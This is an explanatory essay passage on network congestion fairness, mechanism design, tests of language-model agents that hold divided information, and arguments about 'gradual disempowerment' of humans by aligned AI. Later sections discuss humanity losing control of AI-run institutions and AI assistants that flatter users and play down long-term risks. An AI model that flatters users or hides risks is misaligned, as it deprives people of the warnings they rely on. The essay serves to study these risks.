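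In *Prudentia*, Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) measured how twelve popular internet services compete in pairs on a link they controlled. The losing service got 72 per cent of its fair share on average. When the competitor was Mega, a file-sharing service that opens five connections, some services got as little as 16 per cent. Five connections alone would leave about 33 per cent, so something else must have contributed, and Philip and colleagues suspect that sending data in bursts also harms competitors. Most of the operators they spoke to had not known about the unfair outcomes. Companies reward their engineers for making a service faster and have little incentive to check how it affects others.

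### Newer algorithms against older ones

Senders can also cause trouble when they respond to different signals. CUBIC, a successor to Jacobson's algorithm and one of the two most common on the internet, slows down when it detects loss. Google introduced BBR in 2016 to avoid the long queues that loss-based algorithms create. BBR estimates the available bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time, and its first version largely disregarded loss. BBR accounted for about 40 per cent of internet traffic, according to a 2019 census.

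In terms of the theory, CUBIC and BBR respond to different prices for the same link, so nothing ensures that they will settle on a reasonable division. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, confirmed a model in which the first version of BBR gets roughly the fraction

(1 + 1/X)/2

of the link. X is the size of the router's buffer, where packets queue, as a multiple of the amount of data that the path itself holds in transit. The number of CUBIC senders does not appear in the formula. When X is 4, a single BBR sender gets about 62 per cent of the link, whether it competes with one CUBIC sender or nine. When X is 1, it gets almost everything.

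In larger buffers the shares may never settle. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) explains why. About every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending so that the queue can empty and it can measure the shortest round-trip time. CUBIC keeps sending. If CUBIC's window is large at that moment, the queue does not empty and BBR overestimates the round-trip time, by 34 per cent in one experiment. For the next ten seconds BBR sends too much, which causes losses and shrinks CUBIC's window. The next measurement is accurate, so BBR sends less, CUBIC recovers, and the cycle repeats.

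Scherrer and colleagues prove that oscillations of this kind, which engineers usually blame on delay, can occur even if every sender receives its feedback instantly. Near the balance point, if a CUBIC window is slightly too large, then ten seconds later it is too small by a larger amount. The price in the earlier example overshoots in the same way when g is 0.1. Averaging BBR's estimates over several measurements reduces the oscillation but makes BBR slower to detect a change of route.

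Google has since revised BBR twice, and by 2025 all its sites used the third version. Studies disagree about how well this version shares a link:

| Study | Conditions | BBRv3 against CUBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | Emulated 100 Mbps link | Stable, but BBRv3 takes more than its share |
| Sarpkaya and colleagues | Wired testbed, one CUBIC sender | Close to fair with small buffers; BBRv3 gets less than its share with large ones |

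On wireless links, even stability is in doubt. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) reports large swings in throughput, with one algorithm rising towards 7.5 megabits per second while the other falls to 2 or 3. Sarpkaya and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement between studies comes from different round-trip times. When the round-trip time is long, CUBIC is slow to speed up again after a loss, and BBRv3 can take the spare capacity in the meantime.

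Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, used a search program to look for the worst test conditions instead of choosing conditions by hand. Overall, BBRv3 harmed CUBIC much less than the first version of BBR did, but in some cases it was no better. In one test, a long CUBIC transfer took far longer to recover after four ten-second BBRv3 transfers than after four ten-second CUBIC transfers.

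However, the choice of algorithm does not determine how a complete service behaves. Philip and colleagues found that YouTube, which used a version of BBR, was among the least harmful services. On their slower link, the services competing with it got 117 per cent of their fair share on average.

Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, worry less about BBR's unfairness than about the lack of resistance to deploying algorithms that break the sharing norm. They propose that routers divide capacity independently of the senders' algorithms. Some routers already do part of this by giving each connection its own queue and serving the queues in turn. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, found that one such method, FQ-CoDel, made sharing between BBRv3 and CUBIC significantly fairer. A service can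 still gain capacity by opening more connections, so the router also needs a rule about who is entitled to how much capacity.

### Hayek, Hurwicz and what a price leaves out

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that market prices let people use knowledge that no planner could gather. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economize, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The users of the link respond to the price of 0.4 in the same way. Hayek, however, was thinking of conditions that keep changing and of knowledge that people could hardly put into a report. Low and Lapsley prove convergence only for fixed capacities and a fixed set of users, each with a known benefit function.

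Leonid Hurwicz made the comparison of markets and planning mathematical. He described any economic system as a *mechanism*, a set of messages that participants may send and a rule that turns those messages into an outcome. He asked how much information a mechanism needs and whether participants have a reason to follow it. In 1972 he showed that, in an ordinary exchange economy with finitely many people, no mechanism can always reach an efficient outcome, leave everyone at least as well off as without trade, and make honesty everyone's best strategy. The users who offered 0.63 and 1.10 instead of 1 and 3 illustrate the difficulty.

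Even with honest users, a price reflects only the costs built into it. Suppose each unit the second user sends harms an outsider by 0.4, perhaps through pollution from a power station. The link's price is still 0.4 and the rates are still 2.5 and 7.5, because the harm does not affect the load on the link. With the harm counted, the best rates are 5 and 5. If the second user paid an extra 0.4 per unit, the users would choose those rates and the link's own price would fall to 0.2. But someone outside the mechanism has to measure the harm and impose the charge.

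The maximum also depends on whose benefits the sum includes and how each is weighted. According to ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, Kelly's allocation shares the network in proportion to what users choose to pay. The division of 2.5 and 7.5 may be reasonable if the second user's weight is 3 because they need the data more, but the mechanism reaches the same division just as efficiently if the weight is 3 because they are richer. A person without a connection has a weight of zero. Users' responses to the price cannot correct any of this, because the weights are already part of the problem that the price solves.

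## Tests of AI agents that hold separate information

Computers can share an internet link without exchanging messages because the link's price carries the information they need. Many other decisions depend on facts that no price sums up, each known to a different person or system. AI agents, here language models that exchange messages and make decisions, can pool such facts by telling one another what they know if they share a goal. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they often failed to do so.

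### What a message is worth

Marschak and Radner's theory of teams gives a way to measure such failures. The *value of a message* is how much it raises the expected payoff of the team's best joint decision. A message is worth sending if its value exceeds the payoff the team gives up to send it.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which each agent holds one bit. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the order and delivery are independent. The team earns 1 if the second agent correctly decides whether they match. Without a message, the second agent can only guess, so the expected payoff is 0.5. If the first agent reports which connector was ordered, the payoff is 1, so the bit is worth 0.5. If nine in ten orders and nine in ten deliveries were of the first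 type, the expected payoff without a message would be 0.9, and the bit would be worth only 0.1.

The content of the message also matters. In the original example, the agents might exchange their estimates of the probability of a match. Each agent's honest estimate is 50 per cent whatever it has seen, so these messages carry no information.

If a third agent makes the decision, the first agent's bit alone is worth nothing, and neither is the second's, but together they are worth 1/2. If the first two agents each consider only whether their own bit would change the decision, both will stay silent. The two offices with an outdated file format have the same problem, because neither gains by switching alone.

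### The most that discussion can achieve

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent decision making* that no vote or debate can give better decisions on average than the best use of all the agents' private information. Someone with all that information could work out how the vote or debate would end and make the same decision, or find a better one. They use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal never makes it more useful to an ideal decision-maker.

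Voting can fall well short of this limit. Suppose three agents have independent evidence on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. One is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent. A majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time. Someone who knew how reliable each agent was would always follow the first and be right 90 per cent of the time.

Agents often cannot share everything they know, such as their training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the pooled answer by multiplying the probabilities that the agents assign to each option. If the reliable agent favours "yes" and the other two favour "no", the odds are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1 for "yes", although a majority would vote "no". Zhang and colleagues report that their method outperformed leading voting and debate methods on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The agents in those tests all received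 the same question and differed in what they had learned beforehand, so the results do not show how well the method handles evidence that is divided among agents.

Multiplying probabilities is exact only if the prior odds are even and the agents' information is independent once the answer is known. If two agents have read the same report and each is 80 per cent sure, the method gives 94 per cent, although the second agent adds no evidence. It also fails with the connectors, where two estimates of 50 per cent combine to give 50 per cent. Chu and Shen tested a version that corrects for shared evidence on 60 problems about whether a product met an order's requirements. With each of three small models, this version got 44 right, while sending the specifications themselves got all 60 right. But for independent sensor readings, the corrected method matched the exact optimum in all 32 cases with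 both Qwen models they tested.

The limit assumes an ideal decision-maker, but a real model can have all the information and still make mistakes. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and the other knew which entry was needed. When the whole table was available in compressed form, Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases. When the second agent asked for the entry and the first replied, the model was right in all 25, with a quarter of the message allowance. It also got all 25 right from the full table once it had more room to reason.

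Asking first can save a lot of communication. Naming one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits and the reply takes one, whereas an agent that doesn't know which entry is needed must send a number of bits proportional to the size of the table. But in a version with smaller tables, Google's Gemma-4-E4B didn't ask in 32 of 50 exchanges.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have used *hidden-profile* tasks since the 1980s to study divided information in human groups. All members receive some of the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and only the combined facts point to the right answer.

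Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench. In one of them, four community leaders must choose where to evacuate a village. They can reach West City by a bridge, East Town by a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or by walking trails that a mudslide has blocked. Each leader also has one private fact:

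- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two together rule out the tunnel. No single fact rules out either one, so each seems unimportant to the leader who has it, like each connector in the earlier example. The agents also do not know that their information differs.

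Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time on average, but groups with the facts divided among their members did so 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent when a single agent had all the facts. Neither larger models nor models that were better at the tasks alone reliably did better in groups.

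*PACE* (2026) reports an even larger gap for two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 90.5 per cent of the time when it pooled 16 answers based on all the evidence, but 18.2 per cent when its agents debated with the evidence divided among them. In an exploratory test of 50 problems, DeepSeek-R1 14B solved all 50 alone with full evidence, but none when its agents debated with divided evidence. The debates used about 17 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

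#### Why the groups fail

To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to combine them, Li and colleagues changed how the groups communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share key facts and question the leading option, then vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
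| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents can combine the facts once everyone has stated them. In free discussion, they tend to agree before stating their private facts and to choose the option that the shared facts favour. The better models notice when another agent mentions something new and ask for more.

The figures for free discussion are puzzlingly low, given that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0 per cent over all 65 tasks and that 15 of these 18 tasks were a random sample. The gains from better communication may therefore be smaller under other conditions. The instructions also limited each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged agents from sharing, though most of the private facts fit in one sentence.

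Telling agents to share everything was less effective, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23.3 to 46.7 per cent. The model reached 73.3 per cent when it had all the facts. Longer discussion did not reliably help, as accuracy was lower after twenty rounds than after fifteen. Discussion also helped larger groups less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although Li and colleagues tested each of these sizes on only a few tasks.

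Adding a dissenter had opposite effects on different models. When one of four GPT-4.1 agents was told to disagree, accuracy on the three tasks rose to 49.2 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

#### Comparison with people

Human groups have similar difficulties. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarizes, found that groups discuss shared information much more than private information and find the right answer less often when the facts are divided among members.

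Li and colleagues also gave the three tasks to 24 groups of four people, who had fifteen minutes to discuss them by chat. Each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group chose correctly.

| Three tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed just over half the gap for people and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 88.9 per cent, did far better than the human groups. Three tasks are too few for a general ranking, but they show that current models are not necessarily worse than people at sharing the information they hold.

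### TeamGym

Hidden-profile tasks are designed to mislead the group. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead built the team problems in *TeamGym* from real contracts, merger agreements, tax cases, company filings, medical records and software. For each problem, they identified a minimal set of *pivotal* facts that together are enough to support the right decision. If any one is missing, the answer remains uncertain.

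The tests covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3 models under three conditions. In the first, one model receives all the pivotal facts. In the second, each member of a team receives one fact, and a coordinator questions the members one at a time before deciding. The third is like the second, except that the members receive source documents and have to find the facts themselves.

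Dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, and hiding them in documents lowered it by another 19.9. These gaps are between a team and a single copy of the same model, not between a team and a calculated optimum, so they measure what that model loses when its information is divided.

The averages hide large differences between subjects and models. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the twelve collections of problems:

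| Problems | One model, all facts | Team, divided facts | Team, documents | GPT-5.5 alone, all facts | GPT-5.5 team, divided facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4 | 72.5 | 62.9 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Tax calculations | 63.6 | 37.2 | 8.1 | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| Annual reports | 62.5 | 46.6 | 22.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Medical records | 79.3 | 44.8 | 12.5 | 96.6 | 65.5 |
| Questions about code | 49.2 | 34.8 | 8.2 | 84.4 | 43.8 |
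| Code repair | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 72.2 | 19.4 |

The first three columns of figures are averages over all eight models. GPT-5.5 loses little when the facts are divided in the first three subjects, but a lot in medicine and software. Part of its loss may come from the selection of problems, since Park and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts. The repair figures come from only twelve tasks, and the other seven models solved none of these even with all the facts.

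Some teams failed because a model's answer did not follow the required format, mainly with the two Claude models on legal problems. Among legal cases with a valid final decision, dividing the facts lowers performance by 20.5 points, compared with 25.5 points across all legal cases, so formatting errors explain only a small part of the loss.

#### When more talk helps or harms

Very short messages can leave out important information. On contracts and court cases, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

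A coordinator's questions can also be too narrow. In finance problems, teams of Qwen3 models did better when members spoke in turn than when a coordinator questioned them. The gap was 17.8 points when each member had one fact and 31.4 when the facts were concentrated. The increase disappeared when the coordinator invited members to contribute generally instead of asking a specific question, because they no longer limited their replies to what the coordinator had asked.

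Members with nothing useful to contribute can do even more damage, although an ideal decision-maker could ignore their messages. In one set of tax problems, some members had long documents but no pivotal facts, and the team was right only 21.2 per cent of the time. When Park and colleagues removed those members' messages and had the model decide again from the rest, it was right 68.9 per cent of the time.

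Messages can also help without adding facts. In a test with Qwen3-32B as the team members, Park and colleagues took the facts that the members had reported correctly and added the correct inferences the members had drawn from them. Adding the inferences raised the success rate by 14.6 points when Qwen3-32B made the final decision and by 5.7 points when GPT-5.5 did. The inferences helped because the deciding models do not always draw them on their own. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, an inference has no value if the decision-maker already has the facts behind it.

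#### Training a team

Rewarding agents for the team's final decision can improve how they communicate, much as shared training improved results in the beer game. Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on problems built from contracts. Its average score rose from 12.0 to 22.4 per cent, and the coordinator learned to question every member, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. On merger agreements, which were not in the training data, the coordinator still questioned every member, but the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.

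A second experiment, without a coordinator, used problems from company filings and annual reports. The annual-report problems used in training had teams of two or three. When Park and colleagues tested the model on annual reports with teams of four, its score rose from 33.5 to 41.1 per cent. Each experiment was a single training run, so it is unclear how reliable the gains are.

### Right answers from a wrong record

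A team may also reach the right decision while badly informed. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models problems in healthcare and disaster response. The agents had different information, and one had misleading evidence. The shared record also contained false statements.

Across seven models and three settings, the teams answered 64.7 per cent of the questions correctly. They identified the unreliable agent only 14.3 per cent of the time and scored 43.1 per cent on reconstructing a correct record. In one healthcare setting, GPT-5 answered 86.2 per cent of the questions correctly but scored only 33.2 per cent on reconstructing the record.

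The teams often succeeded because the question did not depend on the false information. For example, a team whose record is wrong about the east side of a disaster area may still correctly answer a question about the north side. The error causes harm only when a later decision depends on it. Wan and colleagues had models write broader treatment plans from records that still contained errors, and 43 per cent of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record.

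Even when all the information was reliable, dividing it among the agents reduced the quality of the record by about 34 per cent, but the accuracy of the answers by only 7 to 12 per cent. Tests that score only the answers therefore leave much of this harm unmeasured.

Wan and colleagues had agents resolve conflicts in their evidence and check each statement in the record before answering. Compared with ordinary discussion, this raised the average score for the record by 83 per cent and the accuracy of the answers by 18 per cent.

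### From a single decision to continuing control

A controller that acts repeatedly uses a shared record as an estimate of the plant's state, so errors in the record can affect every later action. The tests described here mostly end after one decision, and the facts do not change while the agents talk. In the plant x' = x + u, if each round of discussion took a tenth of a unit of time, an uncorrected deviation would grow by a factor of 4.5 over fifteen rounds, and measurements from the first round would be badly out of date by the last.

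Most of the groups are also small. TeamGym's legal problems have about seven participants on average, and the 65 HiddenBench tasks have three or four. Stating every fact at the start works well at this size, but the amount of reading grows quickly with the number of agents. If every agent sends one message to all the others, four agents have 12 messages to read in total, and a thousand agents have 999,000. Park and colleagues describe another test, SILO-BENCH, with up to 100 agents, but it uses artificial computing problems with known answers.

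Newer models may do better than these results suggest, since HiddenBench covers models available in 2025 and the strongest model in TeamGym is GPT-5.5. But all the tests reward the agents for a common result, so no agent gains by withholding a fact. An agent negotiating a sale for its owner, by contrast, may have good reason to withhold the lowest price the owner would accept.

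## Do the limits carry over to people who each direct their own AI?

An AI agent that withholds the lowest price its owner would accept is doing what its owner wants. AI researchers use the term *intent alignment* to mean that a system tries to do what its *principal*, the person or organization it acts for, wants. Even if every AI system were aligned in this way, it would be unclear whether the principals could together steer the economy and institutions they share.

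### The claim that loyal AI systems are not enough

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that aligning individual AI systems will not keep humanity in control. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without failing. If AI takes over that work, this dependence disappears and people's ability to steer weakens. Some states funded by oil already need their citizens less than states funded by taxes do, and can ignore them more easily.

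This can happen without any AI system disobeying. Companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend several measures, including AI delegates that represent people's interests. They argue from incentives, not control theory. To align a whole society of people and machines, they suggest drawing on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science.

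Supporters of the claim doubt that giving everyone a personal AI representative would be enough, because companies and governments will have representatives too. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large company, since both rely on human brains. But a company could buy its AI far more computing power than a person can afford, and its many AI systems could pool what they know. Suppose an unknown quantity has variance 1 and each system measures it with independent noise of variance 1. One person's system can estimate it with an average squared error of 0.5, while a company that pools 100 such measurements can reduce the error to about 0.01. A hundred people could do the same, but they would first have to trust one another. Even so, if the company has a representative, a person is better off having one too.

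### Principals as controllers

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment, and models two AI systems that affect each other and have different objectives. Each system's rule can use the states of both, so neither lacks information that the other has. The limits on separate controllers arise because information is local. Neither Perrier nor Kulveit and colleagues apply those limits to people and their AI systems, but the translation is fairly direct:

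| In control theory | In a shared society | Does intent alignment change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The economy and its institutions | No |
| Measurement yᵢ | What principal i and their AI can observe | No |
| Input uᵢ | What they can do, such as buy, invest, vote or sue | No |
| Controller's rule | How they respond to what they observe | Yes, it becomes the rule the principal wants |

The theorem on fixed modes covers every set of linear, time-invariant local rules, including the rules that principals would want their AIs to follow, so alignment cannot remove a fixed mode. If the mode is firmly fixed, no local rule of any kind can move it.

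Capability, unlike alignment, can change which measurements and inputs a person has. A capable AI system may add measurements by reading public records that its principal never had time for, or add inputs by trading in a market that its principal could not have entered. AI can also take inputs away. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer can use AI in place of the strikers.

Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a consumer boycott would have to cut that spending by about 1.4 per cent to reduce total spending by 1 per cent. If consumers' share fell to 7 per cent, they would have to cut their spending by about 14 per cent, and if it fell below 1 per cent, they could not reach the target even by buying nothing. The boycott would then have little effect on total spending, even if perfectly loyal AI systems carried it out.

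The theorems carry over imperfectly because they assume a linear plant whose equations don't change, while societies change their own rules and people adjust to policies they anticipate. The theorems can suggest where joint steering might fail, but they cannot show that a real economy has a fixed mode.

### Trends that those able to act cannot see

An economic fixed mode could be a harmful trend that one group can observe and only another group can affect. Suppose antibiotic-resistant bacteria are spreading from farms. Farmers could reverse the trend by changing how they treat their animals, but they observe only whether the animals are healthy. Hospitals observe the resistant infections but have no influence on the farms. If nothing the hospitals do affects anything the farmers observe, a linear model of this situation has a fixed mode. Each farmer's AI would keep the animals healthy while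 resistance continued to spread.

Real societies usually have some path between the two groups. Hospitals can publish their figures, newspapers can report them, customers can buy other meat and a legislature can restrict the drugs. Any of these gives farmers a measurement that depends on resistance, so the mode is no longer fixed. A message from a hospital's AI to a farmer's AI would do the same with very little effort. Exact fixed modes are therefore probably rare where people can publish and exchange information freely. They are more plausible where a government suppresses the figures or companies keep their activities secret.

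A path can still be too slow. Suppose a harmful trend x obeys x' = λx − u and the strongest possible response is u = U. Once x exceeds U/λ, no response can stop it. If a response takes effect only T years after somebody detects the trend, they have to detect it while x is below (U/λ)e^(−λT).

| The trend doubles every | Delay before the response | Latest detection, as a share of the point of no return |
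|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 71% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 6% |

The difficulty depends on how long the delay is compared with the time the trend takes to double. AI systems that cut the delay from six years to one would make the problem much easier, but if AI also made the trend eight times as fast, people would have to detect it even earlier than before.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence directly, using measures such as the share of output that comes from AI, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. In control terms, these measures would be new sensors that everyone could read. They would help people notice a decline in their influence but would not reverse it.

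Even a farmer who receives the hospital's message may carry on as before, because other people bear most of the harm. Better information alone does not solve this conflict of goals.

### What messages between AI systems can solve

Two AI systems in the position of Witsenhausen's controllers could tell each other what they have measured, and the difficulty disappears if the messages are exact, immediate and trusted. Messages between AI systems also travel faster than most economic effects, which makes good linear rules easier to find.

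AI may speed up the effects as well, however. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2010 Flash Crash, when ordinary trading algorithms entered a feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. A warning that takes a minute to reach the right trader does little good if the effects arrive in seconds.

Some of Witsenhausen's difficulty remains when the channel is noisy or limited. Distrust is harder to deal with, because a faster or clearer channel does not remove it. Suppose a supplier's AI knows the supplier's capacity, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a buyer's AI has to estimate it. The buyer wants the estimate to be correct, but the supplier wants it to be 0.1 too high. If the buyer believed every report, the supplier's AI would add 0.1. The buyer's AI would then subtract 0.1, the supplier's AI would add more, and soon the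 buyer's AI could learn nothing from exact reports.

A vaguer message can still be credible. The supplier's AI reports "low" if the capacity is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the buyer's AI estimates 0.15 or 0.65. At a capacity of exactly 0.3, the supplier would like the estimate to be 0.4, which is halfway between those two estimates, so it has no reason to move the boundary. With this much bias, no arrangement with three or more levels is stable. Economists call unverifiable messages of this kind *cheap talk*.

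Both AI systems are perfectly loyal, which prevents an honest exchange and leaves both the buyer and the supplier worse off. The buyer's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if there is no message and zero if the report is honest. The average squared difference between the buyer's estimate and the one the supplier wants is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if the supplier could prove that its reports were honest.

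Verification could help both sides. For example, the supplier might let the buyer's AI inspect its production records without keeping a copy. This would give the buyer a better measurement without changing either side's goals.

### From teams to rivals

The proof that a team's limits also apply to rivals with the same information and powers is short. Let J be the social cost, a weighted sum of the costs to all principals, and let J* be the lowest social cost that a team can achieve. In any equilibrium, the rivals follow some set of rules that their information allows. A team could have followed the same rules, so

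J(equilibrium) ≥ J*.

This also holds if the rivals choose their rules at random, because the expected cost is then an average of costs that are all at least J*. The rivals don't need to be in equilibrium, since a team could adopt any behaviour based on the same information. The comparison is fair only if the team receives the same messages as the rivals and the same probabilities apply to both.

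The two offices from the discussion of team theory, which each measure x with noise, show how the losses add up. Suppose they are now rivals, and each cares about the whole error but only about its own effort. Office 1 minimizes the average of (x − u₁ − u₂)² + 2u₁², and office 2 does the same with 2u₂² as the last term. The average of the two offices' costs is the same as the team's cost. Each office now sets its input to one seventh of its measurement, instead of the team's one fifth, and leaves more of the work to the other.

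| Who decides | Social cost |
|---|---|
| One central office with both measurements | 0.556 |
| Two offices with a shared goal | 0.600 |
| Two offices with different goals | 0.633 |

The first increase comes from divided information and the second from divided goals. Both would remain even if each office had a perfectly aligned AI system that followed these rules.

Guarantees for teams do not carry over in the same way to people who each direct their own AI. For example, extra information never raises a team's lowest possible cost, because the members can ignore it, but it can leave people with separate interests worse off. Suppose two orchard owners know that frost will destroy one of their harvests, with equal chances for each. A harvest is worth 100, so if they agree to share whatever survives, each is certain of 50. If a person's well-being is the square root of their income, each gets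 7.07 with the agreement and an average of 5 without it. If both learned which harvest would fail before they made the agreement, the owner of the other harvest would have no reason to share.

Now suppose each owner has an AI that accurately predicts where the frost will strike. If the predictions arrive before the owners sign, the owner who will be spared refuses to share, and average well-being drops to 5. Each AI serves its owner well, yet both owners would have been better off, on average, if the forecasts had arrived after they signed.

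### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study this situation from the side of goals and skill. In a delegation game, each principal has one AI agent, and only the agents act. The principals' payoffs depend on what all the agents do. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish four things that can go wrong and develop a measure for each:

- *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
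- *Individual capability* is how well an agent responds to what the others do. It is 1 for the best possible response and 0 for the worst.
- *Collective alignment* is how similar the players' preferences are to one another.
- *Collective capability* is how well the agents work together.

Sourbut and colleagues rescale both sets of payoffs before comparing an agent's preferences with its principal's, because an agent that values every outcome twice as highly as its principal still has the same preferences.

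In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coastal road. The motorway has a payoff of 6 for a car alone on it and 3 for each car if both use it. The coastal road has a payoff of 2 for a car alone on it and 0 for each if both use it. Suppose the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3, although it would be 4 if one car took the coastal road.

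The difference of 1 is the passengers' *welfare regret*, the amount by which they fall short of the best achievable average. They would like an average of 6, but each car would need the motorway to itself, so cooperation cannot close the remaining gap of 2.

If one car were programmed so badly that it took the coastal road anyway, its individual capability would be 0, but the average payoff would rise from 3 to 4. Making an agent better at serving its own principal can therefore make the principals worse off as a group.

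Sourbut and colleagues prove that welfare regret can be arbitrarily large in a game's only equilibrium, even if every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable as an individual. Suppose two companies' agents can each show restraint or compete. Both companies get 100 if both agents show restraint and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, its company gets 101 and the other gets nothing. Each agent does better by competing, whatever the other does, so both companies end up with 1. Adding the same amount to 100 and 101 leaves the equilibrium unchanged and can make the loss arbitrarily large.

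Sourbut and colleagues therefore argue that good outcomes generally require solving all four problems. They also use theory and experiments to study how the four measures determine the principals' welfare and how to estimate the measures from limited observations.

Unlike control theory, welfare regret does not count the loss that arises because agents cannot use each other's observations. If agents have different information, each agent's strategy is a rule that turns its own observations into actions, so the best achievable welfare already reflects this loss. In the example of the two offices, regret would count the increase from 0.600 to 0.633, which better cooperation could remove, but not the increase from 0.556 to 0.600, which only better information could remove.

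### Would loyal advisers prevent the harm?

Critics of the claim expect aligned AI systems to solve many of these problems themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people will still own capital when human work loses its value. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Ownership is very unequal, so power may become concentrated, but some people will still have it.

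The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI systems where their policies were heading, and the systems would warn them. A group this small should be able to reach an agreement, particularly since its members deal with one another repeatedly. The notes argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power even though alignment is solved at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misaligned AI.

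In control terms, the advisers supply missing measurements, and the small number of leaders makes it easier to agree on rules. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it does not show that everyone with a loyal AI would share control. A few dozen leaders could steer the economy well while the other eight billion people have no say in where it goes.

Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, but only if the parties can monitor one another. Suppose two countries each get 3 a year if both limit a dangerous competition and 1 a year if neither does. A country that cheats gets 5 a year until the other finds out, and from then on both get 1. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, a country gains by cheating only if discovery takes seven years or more. This assumes that the cheater never gets far enough ahead to escape retaliation.

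Some people may not want the warnings. In a version of the claim that the notes describe as more persuasive, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers. Many customers choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and those who want to hear the truth become a shrinking minority. Whether this counts as a failure of alignment depends on which wishes the system should serve. A person may want to be safe in twenty years but not want to think about it today. A system that obeys the second wish follows its principal's intentions but does not give the warning that the critics rely on.

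*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the scenarios from another direction, pointing out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

#### Smarter negotiators

Supporters of the claim also think that more capable advisers may not make agreement easier. These advisers might compete harder, for instance by racing to be the first to commit to a tough demand.

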